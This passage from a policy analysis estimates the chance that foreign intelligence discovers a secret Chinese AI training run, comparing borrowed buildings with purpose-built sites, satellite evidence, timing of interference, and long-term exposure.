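These figures are probably too low for a pooled run. Several of the programmes date from before cheap daily satellite images and phones with cameras, and none had to take half a million scarce products away from commercial customers. If the true rate of discovery is three times that of the six exposed programmes, the chance of discovery is 23% over six months and 69% over 27 months. The factor of three is a guess, but at any of these rates discovery is much more likely over 27 months than over six.

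The gap also affects how much an analyst can infer from finding nothing. At the tripled rate, finding nothing would lower a 5% estimate to 3.9% for a six-month run in existing buildings, but to 1.6% for a run at a purpose-built site. The analyst could then be fairly unworried about secret new campuses, but would have learned little about borrowed chips.

The rate of discovery for a new site is highest during construction. Satellite companies keep their old images, so an analyst who becomes suspicious as late as the last week of training can still examine pictures of the foundations. A training run in borrowed buildings leaves fewer such pictures.

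A foreign government must also discover the effort early enough to interfere. If it needs two months to confirm a suspicion and decide what to do, only clues from the first four months of a six-month effort would come in time. At the tripled rate, the chance of finding such a clue in those four months is 16%, compared with 23% over the full six. American analysts took about two years to understand the building in Syria, and the supercomputers that China left off the TOP500 list stayed out of the news for about seven months.

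Training would take 129 days across 95 sites, compared with 95 days across five. The additional month or so of exposure would make discovery slightly more likely, but the number of people and buildings matters far more.

The secret would remain at risk after the training ended. Staff would change jobs, officials would fall out of favour, and someone might eventually want credit for the work. Even without the tripling, the rate from the six exposed programmes gives an 83% chance of exposure within ten years. If Chinese leaders feared sabotage during those first six months, they could still decide to hide the run while expecting it to be exposed later. If they feared sanctions, late exposure would still hurt them, so they would have to keep the secret for as long as they needed foreign chips and machines.
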